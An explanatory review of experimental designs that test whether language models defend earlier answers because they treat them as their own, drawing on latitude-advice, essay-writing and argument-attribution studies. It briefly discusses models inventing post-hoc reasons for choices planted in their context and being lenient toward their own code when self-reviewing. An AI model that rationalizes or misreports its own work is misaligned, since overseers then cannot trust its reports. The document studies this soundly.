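# Testing whether a language model defends an answer because it is its own: experimental designs and controls

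## Two reasons a model may stick to its earlier answer

A chat model, which is a language model that answers messages in a conversation, tends to stick to an answer it has given, sometimes even after someone objects. There are two broad explanations. The model may defend the answer because it treats it as its own, as people often stand by a choice because they made it. Alternatively, because language models continue text, an answer already in the text may make a similar answer more likely, whoever wrote the first one. Both would produce the same visible behavior, so most experiments that try to separate them change what the model can see of its earlier answer, or whose answer it appears to be.

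Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used exchanges like this one in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked a model for the latitude of a place called Ban Pa Sak and offered two options, (a) 16.8 and (b) 25.3. The model picked b. They then told it that another language model, trained on the same dataset and right 70 percent of the time, had picked a, and that it could change its answer. They made up this adviser, its answers and its accuracy. Keeping b would be a mistake here, since the wrong option in this dataset lies 50 percent above or below the true latitude, and 25.3 is about 50 percent above 16.8. Gemma 3 12B, the Google model at the centre of the study, kept its answer in about 61 percent of the trials in which it could see that answer and the advice went against it.

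### What the model receives

On screen, the exchange has two parties and several messages, but the model receives it as one string of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, the software holds a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and content. A chat template, a fixed format that comes with each chat model, joins these messages into a single sequence and adds role tokens, which mark each message as the system's, the user's or the assistant's.

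The string for the Ban Pa Sak exchange has roughly this structure. The first user turn contains the question and its options, with one marker opening the turn and another closing it. The assistant turn, also enclosed in markers, contains "My answer is b". A second user turn contains the message about the other model. The string ends with a marker that opens a new assistant turn, and the model continues from there. If the programmer leaves out that last marker, the model may continue writing the user's message instead of replying to it.

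Chat formats can differ even between models built on the same base. Hugging Face compares two chat models built on Mistral-7B. One template labels every speaker, while the other puts markers around the user's messages and leaves the assistant's replies unlabelled. Because the tokens that set off the assistant's turn vary between models, an experiment that moves an answer into or out of that turn makes a slightly different change in each.

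Only this string carries the earlier answer forward. The conversation doesn't change the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the programming interface to its Claude models is stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the full history with every request. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, describe a model's context as its record of what it wrote. That record can be false. Anthropic tells developers that they can write earlier assistant messages themselves, and many of the experiments on ownership use such messages.

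A prefill is text that an experimenter inserts as if the assistant had already written it. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for an assistant message that comes last in the request and that the model continues. Its models after Claude 4.5 reject prefills of this kind but still accept an invented reply earlier in the history.

From the string the model predicts its reply one token at a time, and each prediction depends on all the text before it, the old answer included. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured how much a single word of that text can matter. Armstrong put a first answer, Yes or No, into the model's own turn ("Is chess a sport?") and then asked a different question about the same subject ("Is chess mainly a hobby?"). The measure, which Armstrong calls coupling, is a difference in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of Yes divided by the probability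 of No:

coupling = log-odds of Yes to question 2, after Yes to question 1 − log-odds of Yes to question 2, after No to question 1

The two conversations differed only in one token, the first answer, and neither included a request for consistency. Changing that token still shifted the later answers in 22 open-weight models, across 3,600 question pairs. Three of the models had no instruction tuning, so chat training cannot fully explain the effect. Armstrong chose the first answers, so they did not reflect the models' own judgement. But the first answer always appeared in the assistant's turn, so the experiment does not show whether the effect would be as strong if the same answer were attributed to another speaker.

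### Five explanations for one behaviour

The simplest explanation is that the model was likely to give the same answer each time, and this may account for much of its apparent loyalty to an earlier answer. A model picks its words partly at random, in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose that on a two-option question it picks one option 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. If it is asked twice, without seeing its first reply, it will give the same answer both times in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of cases.

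Generic in-context consistency is the tendency to continue in line with whatever the context already says, whoever wrote it. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real conversation in which a user asked for code that clusters data with UMAP, then three turns later asked for t-SNE instead. With the earlier reply in its context, the model carried a distance measure over from the old code into the new, where it caused a bug. Without that reply, it wrote correct code. Nobody had criticised the distance measure, so the model had no position to defend. In their main comparisons, Huang and colleagues also kept the assistant replies from the original chat logs, so the tested models were conditioning on replies they had not written.

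A third possibility is a trained habit specific to the assistant role. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gives a small example using the wrong answer 3 to the sum 1 + 1. When the wrong answer was in the assistant's turn, the model ended the turn without correcting it. When the same words were in the user's message, the model pointed out the error. Tsui traces the difference to fine-tuning conversations, where retractions are rare. In most of the datasets Tsui examined, the median example contained no correction marker such as "Wait" or "However". In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view and call the failure to self-correct "a chat-template artifact". In their interpretation, instruction tuning rewards a model for responding to what users and tools send it, and gives it little practice in rejecting its own text.

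But role habits may not always favour the earlier answer. According to *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025), instruction-tuned models accept misinformation more readily from the user role than from the assistant role. Such a habit would make a model abandon its earlier answer when a user objects.

Keeping an answer can also be reasonable if the model has grounds to think it is more reliable than its adviser. Gemma 3 12B got about 76 percent of the latitude questions right, and the fictitious adviser had a stated accuracy of 70 percent, so a model with good information about its own record could sensibly prefer its own answer. Kumaran and colleagues suggest something close to this when they describe a visible answer as a proxy for the evidence that produced it. How much the model should rely on this proxy is debatable, because it sees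 the question again and its weights still contain whatever knowledge led to its first answer. The old answer may therefore add little that the model could not work out again.

Ownership-specific defence occurs when a model resists giving up an answer more strongly because it treats the answer as its own, with text, position, format and reliability held equal. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that rate their own code and actions, draws a parallel with two human biases. People with a commitment bias put more into a failing course of action because they started it, and those with a choice-supportive bias look back on a past decision more favourably than on the options they turned down.

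A prompt can identify an answer's author in a sentence (stated authorship) or only by placing the answer in the assistant's role slot (implied authorship). The answer's actual origin is a separate matter, because the prompt may credit a model with text that came from somewhere else. Khullar and colleagues vary attribution and origin independently because a model might respond to signs that it wrote a text, regardless of how the prompt attributes it.

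### Splitting the effect into parts

The basic measure is the keep rate, the share of trials in which the final answer matches the earlier one. An experimenter can take it with the earlier answer hidden, with the answer shown as someone else's, and with the answer shown as the model's own. The total effect of seeing the answer then splits in two:

keep(shown as own) − keep(hidden)
= [keep(shown as another's) − keep(hidden)] + [keep(shown as own) − keep(shown as another's)]

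In an invented example, a second prompt asks the model with the 80–20 split for a final answer. The model keeps its first answer in 68 percent of trials when it cannot see that answer, 85 percent when the prompt presents it as another model's, and 88 percent when the prompt presents it as the model's own. Showing the answer as the model's own therefore raises the rate by 20 points. Of these, 17 also appear when the answer is presented as another model's, so they count as generic consistency. The other 3 are apparent ownership. An experimenter who compared only the hidden and own-answer conditions would find the 20-point rise and might attribute all of it to self-defence.

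The five explanations leave different traces in the three rates:

| Explanation | Hidden | Shown as another's | Shown as own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same disposition | sets the starting level | no further change | no further change |
| Generic in-context consistency | no effect | raises the rate | raises it equally |
| Assistant-role habit | no effect of the answer's slot | depends on where the answer stands | may raise or lower the rate |
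| Reliability inference | no effect of the earlier answer | raises the rate if the other source seems competent | raises it further if the model rates itself higher |
| Ownership-specific defence | no effect | no effect | raises the rate |

If the true keep rates are 85 and 88 percent, an experiment needs about 2,000 independent trials in each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting the 3-point gap at the usual 5 percent threshold. Few designs are that precise. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) replayed a model's worked answers either as its own previous turn or as another participant's solution. Ni detected no difference in how well the two presentations protected a correct answer, but could not rule out a difference of five points.

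The share of the effect attributed to ownership depends slightly on the scale. In the invented example, it is 15 percent when measured in percentage points (3 of 20) and 21 percent in log-odds, which give more weight to gains near the top of the scale. The method can't detect an ownership effect when the model keeps every answer, as Gemma 3 12B did when its answer was visible and the adviser's choice was blank. Challenging the model lowers these rates so that the conditions can be compared, provided the experimenter uses the same challenge in all three.

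The more serious problem is that keep(shown as own) minus keep(shown as another's) rarely isolates ownership, because changing the author usually changes other things too, such as the wording of the prompt. When Kumaran and colleagues attributed the first answer to another model, their prompt invited the model to change the original answer of "LLM 1" instead of "your original answer". They also added a statement that was not in the original prompt, that the accuracy of LLM 1 was unknown. The new prompt therefore changed the author, the apparent reliability of the answer and the nature of the request at once.

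The role of the message containing the answer also tends to differ between conditions. Ni put the own-answer replays in the assistant's turn of a three-message conversation and the quoted replays inside a single user message. Any gap between them could come from this difference in format, and a format effect in the opposite direction could hide a real ownership effect.

Even with wording and format matched, subtracting one rate from the other does not show which of them moved. The same 3-point difference could come from a model that protects its own answers or from one that discounts answers from strangers. The 17-point component also reflects more than continuing the text, because another model's answer is evidence about the truth, and a reader with no tendency towards consistency would still give it some weight. Separating these explanations requires a design that varies stated author,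 role slot and stated reliability independently.

The distinction matters in practice when models check their own work, as coding agents do when they review changes they have just made. If generic consistency accounts for most of the effect, a model would be about as lenient towards another system's answer if it appeared in the same place, and hiding the earlier answer should remove the problem. Only the ownership component would resemble self-serving rationalization, in which someone finds reasons for a conclusion because it is theirs.

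Even a clean ownership effect would not show that the model has a motive for defending its answer. A model could learn from human writing that speakers stand by what they have said, and reproduce that pattern without having any interest in the outcome. Li and colleagues test for what they call a functional self, meaning that a system can distinguish material that came from its own role from material that came from another source. They set subjective experience aside because it has no accepted external test.

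## Showing or hiding the earlier answer

Hiding the earlier answer is the simplest way to find out how much seeing it matters. The comparison is needed because a model is likely to give the same answer again even when it can't see the first one. A model that splits 80–20 between two answers, for instance, repeats itself 68 percent of the time.

A model can repeat its earlier answer more often than expected without seeing it, simply because it tends to favour the same option each time. Totals over many questions can hide this. Suppose the model picks option a 80 percent of the time on half of the questions, and option b 80 percent of the time on the other half. Overall it picks a and b equally often, so an experimenter who looked only at the totals might think it was guessing and expect the two attempts to match half the time. In fact they match 68 percent of the time. The extra 18 points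 could be mistaken for the model defending its first answer, but it never saw that answer. The first answer only indicates which option the model probably favoured on that question.

### The free-choice artefact

*On the Mathematics of the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Selinger and Tapp, 2018) describes how psychologists made the same mistake for about fifty years. In a typical free-choice experiment, a participant ranks 15 household objects, chooses between two that they ranked close together, such as the 7th and the 9th, and then ranks all 15 again. The spread is the number of places the chosen object rises plus the number the rejected one falls. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when their actions and attitudes conflict, and change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort. Someone who chose a hairdryer over a toaster should therefore think less of the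 toaster afterwards, and researchers took a positive average spread as evidence of this change in attitude.

Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the spread can be positive even if nobody changes their mind, because a ranking is a noisy measure of what someone likes. If a participant ranks the toaster 7th and the hairdryer 9th but then takes the hairdryer, they probably liked hairdryers more than the first ranking suggested. Their second ranking will then tend to put the hairdryer higher, so the choice predicts the shift without causing it.

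Chen and Risen added a control group that ranked the objects twice before choosing. Their choice cannot have affected either ranking, but it is equally good evidence of their tastes. Any spread in this group is therefore an artefact, and only the additional spread in the ordinary group can be due to choosing. In their experiment, the additional spread was small and gave dissonance theory only weak support.

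Selinger and Tapp describe a design that needs no control group. Every participant chooses between the same two objects, which the experimenter fixes in advance. Swapping a participant's two rankings reverses the sign of the expected spread. If the participant's tastes never change, both rankings come from the same distribution, so the swap must also leave the expected spread unchanged, which is possible only if it is zero. The equivalent for a language model is an answer that the experimenter fixes without looking at what the model would say. Such an answer carries no information about the model's preferences, but it is of limited use in an experiment on ownership because it is not the model's own.

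Experimenters can control for existing preferences more directly with language models, because they can erase the model's first choice before asking again. The rate at which the model then repeats that choice is the hidden baseline, which includes any effect of its existing preferences.

### Whether hiding the text removes the choice

The repair assumes that a choice survives only in the text. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested this with a guessing game on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten numbered options, with instructions to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Shkolnikov's program wrote the "DONE" itself, so every run of a game had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state. Any secret choice would have been the same in every run. But when Shkolnikov then asked which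 option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across the ten options.

In another version, the system message told the model that its secret choice was index 8, and the model then put about 99.9 percent of its answer probability on that option. Shkolnikov also sampled a choice from the model and wrote it into the conversation, and the model's later answers matched that choice in about 99 percent of cases. When asked why it had chosen an option, a model also gave a reason for whichever choice was in the text, so it could have come up with the reason after the choice was made.

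A model may still favour one of the ten options before it writes anything, but this preference is the same in every run, and a hidden baseline measures it. The runs begin to differ only when the sampler draws a token, so deleting that token removes the difference. If a model reasons in writing before it answers, its choice may also appear in the reasoning, and the experimenter has to remove it there too.

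Shkolnikov asked the models which option they had chosen, and the text contained the correct reply, so the 99 percent figures do not measure how hard a model defends a choice. To measure that, a researcher has to ask the original question again and give the model a chance to answer differently.

### Gemma's answer, visible and blanked out

Kumaran and colleagues designed their latitude experiment to compare showing the model its first answer with hiding it. Their second prompt replayed the first exchange, with the model's turn reading either "My answer is b" or, when the answer was hidden, "My answer is xx". The fictitious adviser supported the model's first answer, supported the other option, or gave "xx" in place of an answer. The adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50 to 100 percent in steps of ten. These variations combined to make 36 conditions, and Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions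 in each.

They measured the model's confidence without asking for it. After the words "My answer is:", the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. If x_a and x_b are the scores for the two options, the confidence in a is

confidence(a) = exp(x_a / τ) / [exp(x_a / τ) + exp(x_b / τ)]

Kumaran and colleagues used 40,000 other latitude questions to choose the constant τ that makes the model's confidence match its accuracy as closely as possible, and set it at 3.3. If the score for a is 3.3 higher than the score for b, the unadjusted formula (τ = 1) gives a confidence of 96 percent and the adjusted one 73 percent. Because the measurement adds nothing to the conversation, they could record the model's initial confidence and then hide both the answer and the confidence from the model, which is impossible with human participants.

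The model's final answer differed from its first in 32.5 percent of trials when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1 percent when it was visible. Showing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Most of the gap in change rates came from trials in which the adviser disagreed. In those trials, the model changed its earlier answer 85.0 percent of the time when that answer was hidden and 39.2 percent when it was visible. When the adviser agreed, the model almost never changed its answer. With no usable advice, it never changed a visible answer but, judging from the averages, changed a hidden one about 12 percent of the time.

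The trials without usable advice give a cleaner estimate of the effect of showing the answer, because they give the model no new information about the question. Kumaran and colleagues compared the model's final confidence in these trials with that of an ideal observer, which starts from the model's initial confidence and updates it by Bayes' rule. On average, the model's confidence was 0.001 too high when the answer was hidden and 0.210 too high when it was visible.

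Opposing advice complicates the comparison, because the model overreacted to it when its own answer was hidden. Suppose it is 80 percent confident in b, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time picks a. Bayes' rule gives

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

so it should stay with b, at a confidence of 63 percent. In the hidden condition Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as the rule prescribes. Even an adviser with a stated accuracy of 50 percent, whose opinion on a two-option question is worthless, changed the model's answer more often than not when its initial confidence was below 0.77.

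Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may make models too deferential. The prompt may also lead the model to follow the advice. When "xx" replaces the first answer, the adviser's option is the only answer left in the conversation, so a general tendency to stay consistent with answers in the context would favour it. When the first answer is visible, the conversation contains two competing answers. The 46-point drop in the change rate could therefore come partly from this general tendency, regardless of who gave the first answer.

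The extra resistance from seeing the first answer also offset much of the model's overreaction to opposing advice. After such advice, the model's confidence in its first answer was 0.300 too low when that answer was hidden and 0.086 too high when it was visible. An experimenter therefore cannot assume that the change rate with the answer hidden is rational and that any lower rate shows stubbornness.

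The hidden condition also differs from asking the question again. The model reads that "xx" has replaced its original answer and that it can change this answer if it wants, but it cannot tell what would count as a change. A useful extra baseline would leave out the first exchange and give the question and the advice in a single message. If results differed between this baseline and the hidden condition, the odd wording would account for some of the shown–hidden gap.

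The rise in confidence is weaker as separate evidence than it may appear, because the model samples its answer from the same logits used to measure confidence. Anything that makes it more likely to write b, including a tendency to copy, also raises its measured confidence in b. Kumaran (2026) later found, in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, that token probabilities follow the evidence and the correctness of an answer, while a model's stated confidence reflects its readiness to commit. This supports Kumaran and colleagues' earlier decision to use logits. But they had calibrated their confidence scores on first answers, and the scores no longer matched the model's accuracy once an earlier answer was visible.

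The shown–hidden gap appeared in three other models as well:

| Model | Overall fall in change rate when the answer is visible | Opposing advice, answer hidden | Opposing advice, answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | 81.8% | 36.2% |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, behaved differently from the other models. Without usable advice, it changed a hidden answer 35.2 percent of the time and a visible one only 0.7 percent of the time, a larger effect than Gemma's. Yet when an adviser disagreed, making the answer visible hardly reduced how often the model changed it. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, since the model was so sensitive to contradiction that it changed its answer in nearly every trial. Still, a strong tendency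 to repeat an unchallenged answer does not guarantee resistance to a challenge, so an experiment on defence needs to measure both. DeepSeek's 7B chat model changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed than when the adviser disagreed, so the researchers did not analyse it further.

Kumaran and colleagues call the effect a choice-supportive bias, including in the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. Other researchers use the term for a different effect, in which a model credits the option it chose with more good features than the one it rejected. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* reports tests of 19 models on tasks of this sort, adapted from studies of people. In *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured a difference of 0.321 between chosen and rejected options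 in the positive features GPT-4o-mini assigned them, and 0.120 for GPT-4o. After fine-tuning on 2,500 examples that separated the facts about an option from whether anyone had chosen it, the differences were −0.068 and 0.010. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the bias to training text in which praise usually accompanies the chosen option.

### Copying and the pull of the context

A model that sees its earlier answer might copy it without using the question again. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with a task that Gemma always gets right, deciding which of a pair of two-digit numbers is even. In some trials they replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for its own correct answer. It must therefore have been using the question, and they conclude that copying does not explain the effect.

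The result rules out blind copying, but the model still kept the planted error in about a quarter of the trials, on a task where it would otherwise make no mistakes. That figure averages over all three kinds of advice, so the adviser may have caused some of these errors.

A model that is only partly pulled towards the visible answer could also pass this test, and the pull could still have a large effect on harder questions. For example, seeing an answer might add 3 to the log-odds of giving it again. If the log-odds of choosing the wrong number on the odd–even task were −5, the pull would raise them to −2, which raises the probability from less than 1 percent to 12 percent. The model would still reject the planted answer 88 percent of the time. On a question where the model splits 80–20 between two answers, the same pull would raise the keep rate from 68 to 96 percent. To exclude partial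 copying, experimenters therefore have to plant answers in questions on which the model is unsure.

The second control tests whether a visible answer has an advantage simply because models favour information in the conversation over facts they have to recall. In the latitude task, the earlier answer is in the conversation, while the facts about the city are in the model's weights, so such a preference would favour a visible answer whoever gave it. To put the facts in the prompt too, Kumaran and colleagues invented cities with four-letter names and supplied 400 city–latitude pairs. The model got 76.0 percent of these questions right, about the same as before. It changed its answer in 33.2 percent of trials when the answer was hidden and 17.2 percent when it was visible.

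The 16-point gap is smaller than the 19.4-point gap in the original task. According to the main text, the two effects are not significantly different, but according to a caption in the supplement, the new one is significantly lower. Either way, most of the effect remained when both the answer and the facts were in the context, so a preference for information in the context over knowledge in the weights cannot explain it.

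Generic in-context consistency could still explain the result, however, because the earlier answer is far easier to reuse than the facts. To use the facts, the model has to find the right pair among 400 and compare its latitude with the two options. The earlier answer appears once, near the end of the prompt, in almost the format that the final answer requires. A closer test would place the relevant pair next to the earlier answer, or state the correct option just as briefly.

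Neither control changes which source the model attributes the answer to. Kumaran and colleagues base their claim about ownership on another experiment, in which they presented the visible answer as a different model's.

### Essays written by choice

An experimenter can also leave the earlier text in view and vary whether the model appears to have chosen to write it. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2025) did this with GPT-4o in *Kernels of Selfhood*, using induced compliance, a method from research on cognitive dissonance. In human studies, people who write an essay against their own views often move towards the essay's position, especially if they believe they chose to write it.

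In the first of two studies, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 on the normal distribution as a control. The researchers then told the model that the next task was unrelated and asked for its "true perceptions" of Putin, telling it not to base them on the essay. It answered four questions on a seven-point scale. The combined score averaged 1.04 standard deviations after a favourable essay, −1.03 after a hostile one and almost exactly zero after the control.

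Lehr and colleagues recognised that this might be what they call a context window effect, in which praise in the conversation leads to more praise. They therefore varied the request in the second study. Some prompts told GPT-4o that it could "freely choose" which kind of essay to write, but added that the researchers already had more of one kind and would find the other more useful. Other prompts ordered it to write one kind. Each of the six conditions had 150 conversations, and the essay stayed in the context throughout.

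The researchers steered the model towards a particular essay even when they offered it a choice, so the essay it wrote is weak evidence of its earlier opinion. This avoids the free-choice artefact, and Selinger and Tapp note that Chen and Risen's criticism does not apply to induced compliance.

The ratings moved a long way even when the model had no choice. Compared with a control essay written under the same kind of request, a favourable essay raised the rating by 0.95 standard deviations when the model was ordered to write it and by 1.24 when it was nominally given a choice. A hostile essay lowered the rating by 0.81 and 1.09 respectively. Roughly three quarters of the full effect was therefore present without the offer of a choice, though the difference between ordered and nominally chosen essays was statistically significant for both favourable and hostile essays.

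Lehr and colleagues attribute the additional shift to "a functional analog" of the human sense of self. They also considered a simpler explanation, that GPT-4o wrote more persuasive essays when it had a choice and then responded to the better arguments. To check this, they had Claude 3.5, an Anthropic model, rate all 600 essays about Putin on four measures of their quality and positivity. Adjusting for these ratings did not noticeably reduce the effect of choice.

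The check makes it less likely that the essays differed in overall quality, but four ratings cannot capture everything in an essay that might affect the later answers. For instance, an essay written in response to an offer might contain fewer reservations. Swapping the essays would test more directly whether their text or the wording of the request causes the larger shift. The experimenter would put essays from the choice condition after an order to write them, and essays from the no-choice condition after an offer, then ask the same questions. The text would be responsible if the larger shift still occurred with essays from the choice condition, and the wording of the request would be responsible if it still occurred after an offer.

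Even then, the wording might matter for reasons unrelated to the self. The choice wording mentioned both kinds of essay and explained what the researchers needed, while the order did neither. The choice wording also raised ratings of Putin by about 0.1 after the control essay, which had nothing to do with him. This general rise cannot explain why favourable and hostile essays both had larger effects, but it shows that the wording affected the answers in at least one way unrelated to standing by an opinion.

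In their *PNAS* letter *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) reported three variations on the first study. In each, either the model wrote the essay or the user supplied it. They ran one variation through the chat interface and one through the API. In the third, they put the whole exchange into a single message and labelled the essay as the model's or the user's. The ratings moved in the direction of the essay in every condition, so an essay could sway the model even if the model had not written it.

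Cummins and colleagues also argue that small changes of wording can have large and unintuitive consequences, which is a reasonable objection to the choice result. They add that any effect in a language model is an effect of its context. This is true, but it doesn't settle whether a model defends its own statements, because a model that did would also have to learn from the context which statements were its own. Their experiments show that the essay's content is enough to move the ratings. They repeated only the first study, in which every prompt offered a choice, so they did not test whether offering one moves the ratings further.

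Lehr and colleagues, in *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), reject the charge that they treated the model as human, noting that they described its behaviour as mimicry and did not claim it was sentient. They also present new data against the letter's evidence. Their original finding about choice comes from one model, GPT-4o, writing about one politician.

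## Telling the model who gave the answer

An experimenter can also leave the earlier answer in view and change only what the prompt says about its author. If a model defends an answer because it treats the answer as its own, it should be more willing to change it when the prompt attributes it to another model. But an answer's author is also evidence of how reliable the answer is, and most of these experiments change both apparent ownership and expected reliability.

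### Gemma's answer under another model's name

Kumaran and colleagues tried this with their latitude questions. In the original experiment, Gemma changed its first answer in 32.5 percent of trials when that answer was hidden and 13.1 percent when it was visible. In the new version, they told Gemma that the first answer came from another language model of similar size, LLM 1, and renamed the adviser LLM 2. Gemma now changed the answer in 31.3 percent of trials when it was hidden and 33.2 percent when it was visible, a difference that was not statistically significant.

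Gemma ended with the first answer 67.5 percent of the time when that answer was hidden, 66.8 percent when it was shown as another model's, and 86.9 percent when it was shown as Gemma's own. If these rates are taken at face value, generic consistency accounts for −0.7 points of the original 19.4-point effect and ownership accounts for 20.1 points.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the result similarly. They describe an irrational bias towards the original answer "as long as it is its own", and connect it with research on people. In one experiment they cite, participants watched a field of moving dots, chose between two possible directions, then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned towards the side they had chosen. One explanation is that people commit to a choice and stop keeping track of the alternatives, which saves effort and keeps later decisions consistent with earlier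 ones.

The published changes affect only the second user message, so the answer apparently stayed in the assistant's turn with the same wording. If that wording or position had moved Gemma towards b regardless of who wrote the answer, the effect should have persisted under the new label. At the very least, a few sentences placed later in the prompt were enough to cancel the effect.

However, besides naming an author, those sentences also described LLM 1's accuracy as unknown, while giving LLM 2's as a percentage. A model could take this as a hint to disregard LLM 1. If Gemma did, it would change the answer about as often as when the answer was hidden from it, which is what happened.

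The invitation to change the answer also differed between the two versions, since changing "the original answer of LLM 1" is more like marking someone else's work than taking back one's own. A neutral invitation, such as "you can give a different answer if you want", would have worked in both.

The hidden trials address part of this problem. If the new wording had made Gemma more likely to change answers in general, its change rate should also have risen when it could not see the answer, but the rate stayed about the same. However, Gemma could not discount LLM 1's answer without seeing it, so these trials cannot show how the remark about accuracy affected Gemma when the answer was visible.

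Averaging over the three kinds of advice creates another uncertainty, because opposite effects can cancel out. As an invented example, suppose that without seeing LLM 1's answer, Gemma departed from it in 82 percent of trials with opposing advice, 12 percent with no usable advice and none with supporting advice, an average of 31.3 percent. If seeing the answer reduced the 12 percent to zero but raised the 82 percent to almost 100, the average would rise only slightly, to about 33 percent, even though seeing the answer had stopped Gemma from departing from it in trials without usable advice. Those are therefore the trials to compare.

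*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) studies how models respond to wrong answers from different sources. One pair of prompts attributes the wrong answer either to a verified expert source or to a user who is "pretty sure", so the speaker's confidence changes along with the speaker. In a second, more closely matched pair, one sentence identifies the speaker as the expert source or the user, and the next, which reports the wrong answer, is identical in both prompts. In a latitude experiment built this way, the first sentence would name either Gemma or LLM 1, and everything after it would be the same, including any remark about accuracy.

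### What another model's answer is worth

An answer from someone else is evidence about the question, while an answer of one's own may not be. Suppose a model thinks option A has a 60 percent chance of being right. It then hears A from a source that is right 75 percent of the time and whose mistakes are independent of its own. By Bayes' rule, its belief in A should rise to

0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 0.82

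Now suppose that the model has no such source, and only sees that it answered A itself a moment ago. If it drew that answer at random from its own belief, it had a 60 percent chance of drawing A whether or not A is right. Its belief should therefore stay where it was:

0.6 × 0.6 / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.60

An ideal reasoner would give more weight to another model's answer than to its own. A model's own answer could still be useful if the model couldn't recover its earlier belief, but Gemma's confidence was near ideal in the hidden trials without usable advice, which suggests that it could.

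Gemma did the opposite of the ideal. Seeing its own answer raised its confidence by 0.21, which would take a model from 75 to 96 percent. That rise would be justified only if the answer had come from an independent source that was right about 89 percent of the time, well above Gemma's own accuracy of 76 percent. Yet Gemma gave no apparent weight to the answer of LLM 1, a model of similar size.

Not knowing LLM 1's accuracy does not necessarily justify ignoring its answer. For a single answer to a two-option question, only the expected accuracy matters. If a reasoner considers every accuracy between 50 and 100 percent equally likely, it should expect 75 percent, and its belief should rise from 60 to 82 percent as before. Ignoring LLM 1 makes sense only if the reasoner expects it to do no better than chance.

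Similar models tend to make similar mistakes, which is a better reason to discount LLM 1's answer. Suppose that half the time LLM 1's answer is another draw from the first model's belief, and half the time it is independent and 75 percent accurate. LLM 1 then answers A with probability 0.675 if A is right and 0.425 if A is wrong, so its answering A should raise a 60 percent belief in A to about 70 percent. That is less than the 82 percent a fully independent answer would justify, but more than the model's own answer would.

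So a difference in reliability would not explain why Gemma favoured its own answer if Gemma had weighed reliability correctly. But Gemma overreacted to opposing advice in the main experiment, so it may also have overreacted to the word "unknown". The result could come from attachment to its own answer, or from a general tendency to favour any visible answer, which the remark about accuracy suppressed in the only condition that included it. Adding the same remark to the own-answer prompt would help to distinguish these explanations.

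A model has more reason to consult its earlier answer when that answer comes with an argument, because the argument contains results that the model would otherwise have to work out again. Suppose a model is unsure whether 17 × 24 is 408 or 418. It learns nothing new from seeing that it said 408 earlier. But if it also sees its working (17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408), it can check each step, and may become certain of an answer that it could not have reached in one go.

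An argument's steps are equally sound whoever wrote them, so the author should matter less when more of the reasoning is written out. Authorship still matters for anything the reader cannot check, such as a fact the writer recalled. An argument is also better evidence for its conclusion when the writer considered the question freely than when the writer was told to defend that conclusion.

### When the supposed self argues for the other side

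Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tested whether a written argument influences a model differently when the model is told that it wrote the argument. They first told a model to defend a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in 1, 3, 5 or 10 sentences, without hedging. In a new session, they asked the model the question normally. If it answered correctly, they showed it the argument for the wrong option and asked again. In the anonymous condition, they named no author. In the self-attributed condition, they added a note saying that the reasoning was "produced by you in a separate earlier session" in which the model had been asked the same question.

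Their measure, the answer flip rate, is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons after reading the argument. It is a form of yield rate:

flip rate = P(final answer is wrong | first answer was right and an argument was available)

The Self-Attribution Delta is the flip rate with the note minus the flip rate without it. They drew 2,052 questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 school, university and professional subjects, and averaged over the four argument lengths:

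| Model | Flip rate, anonymous | Flip rate, attributed to the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | +4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | +18.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | +7.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | +2.9 |

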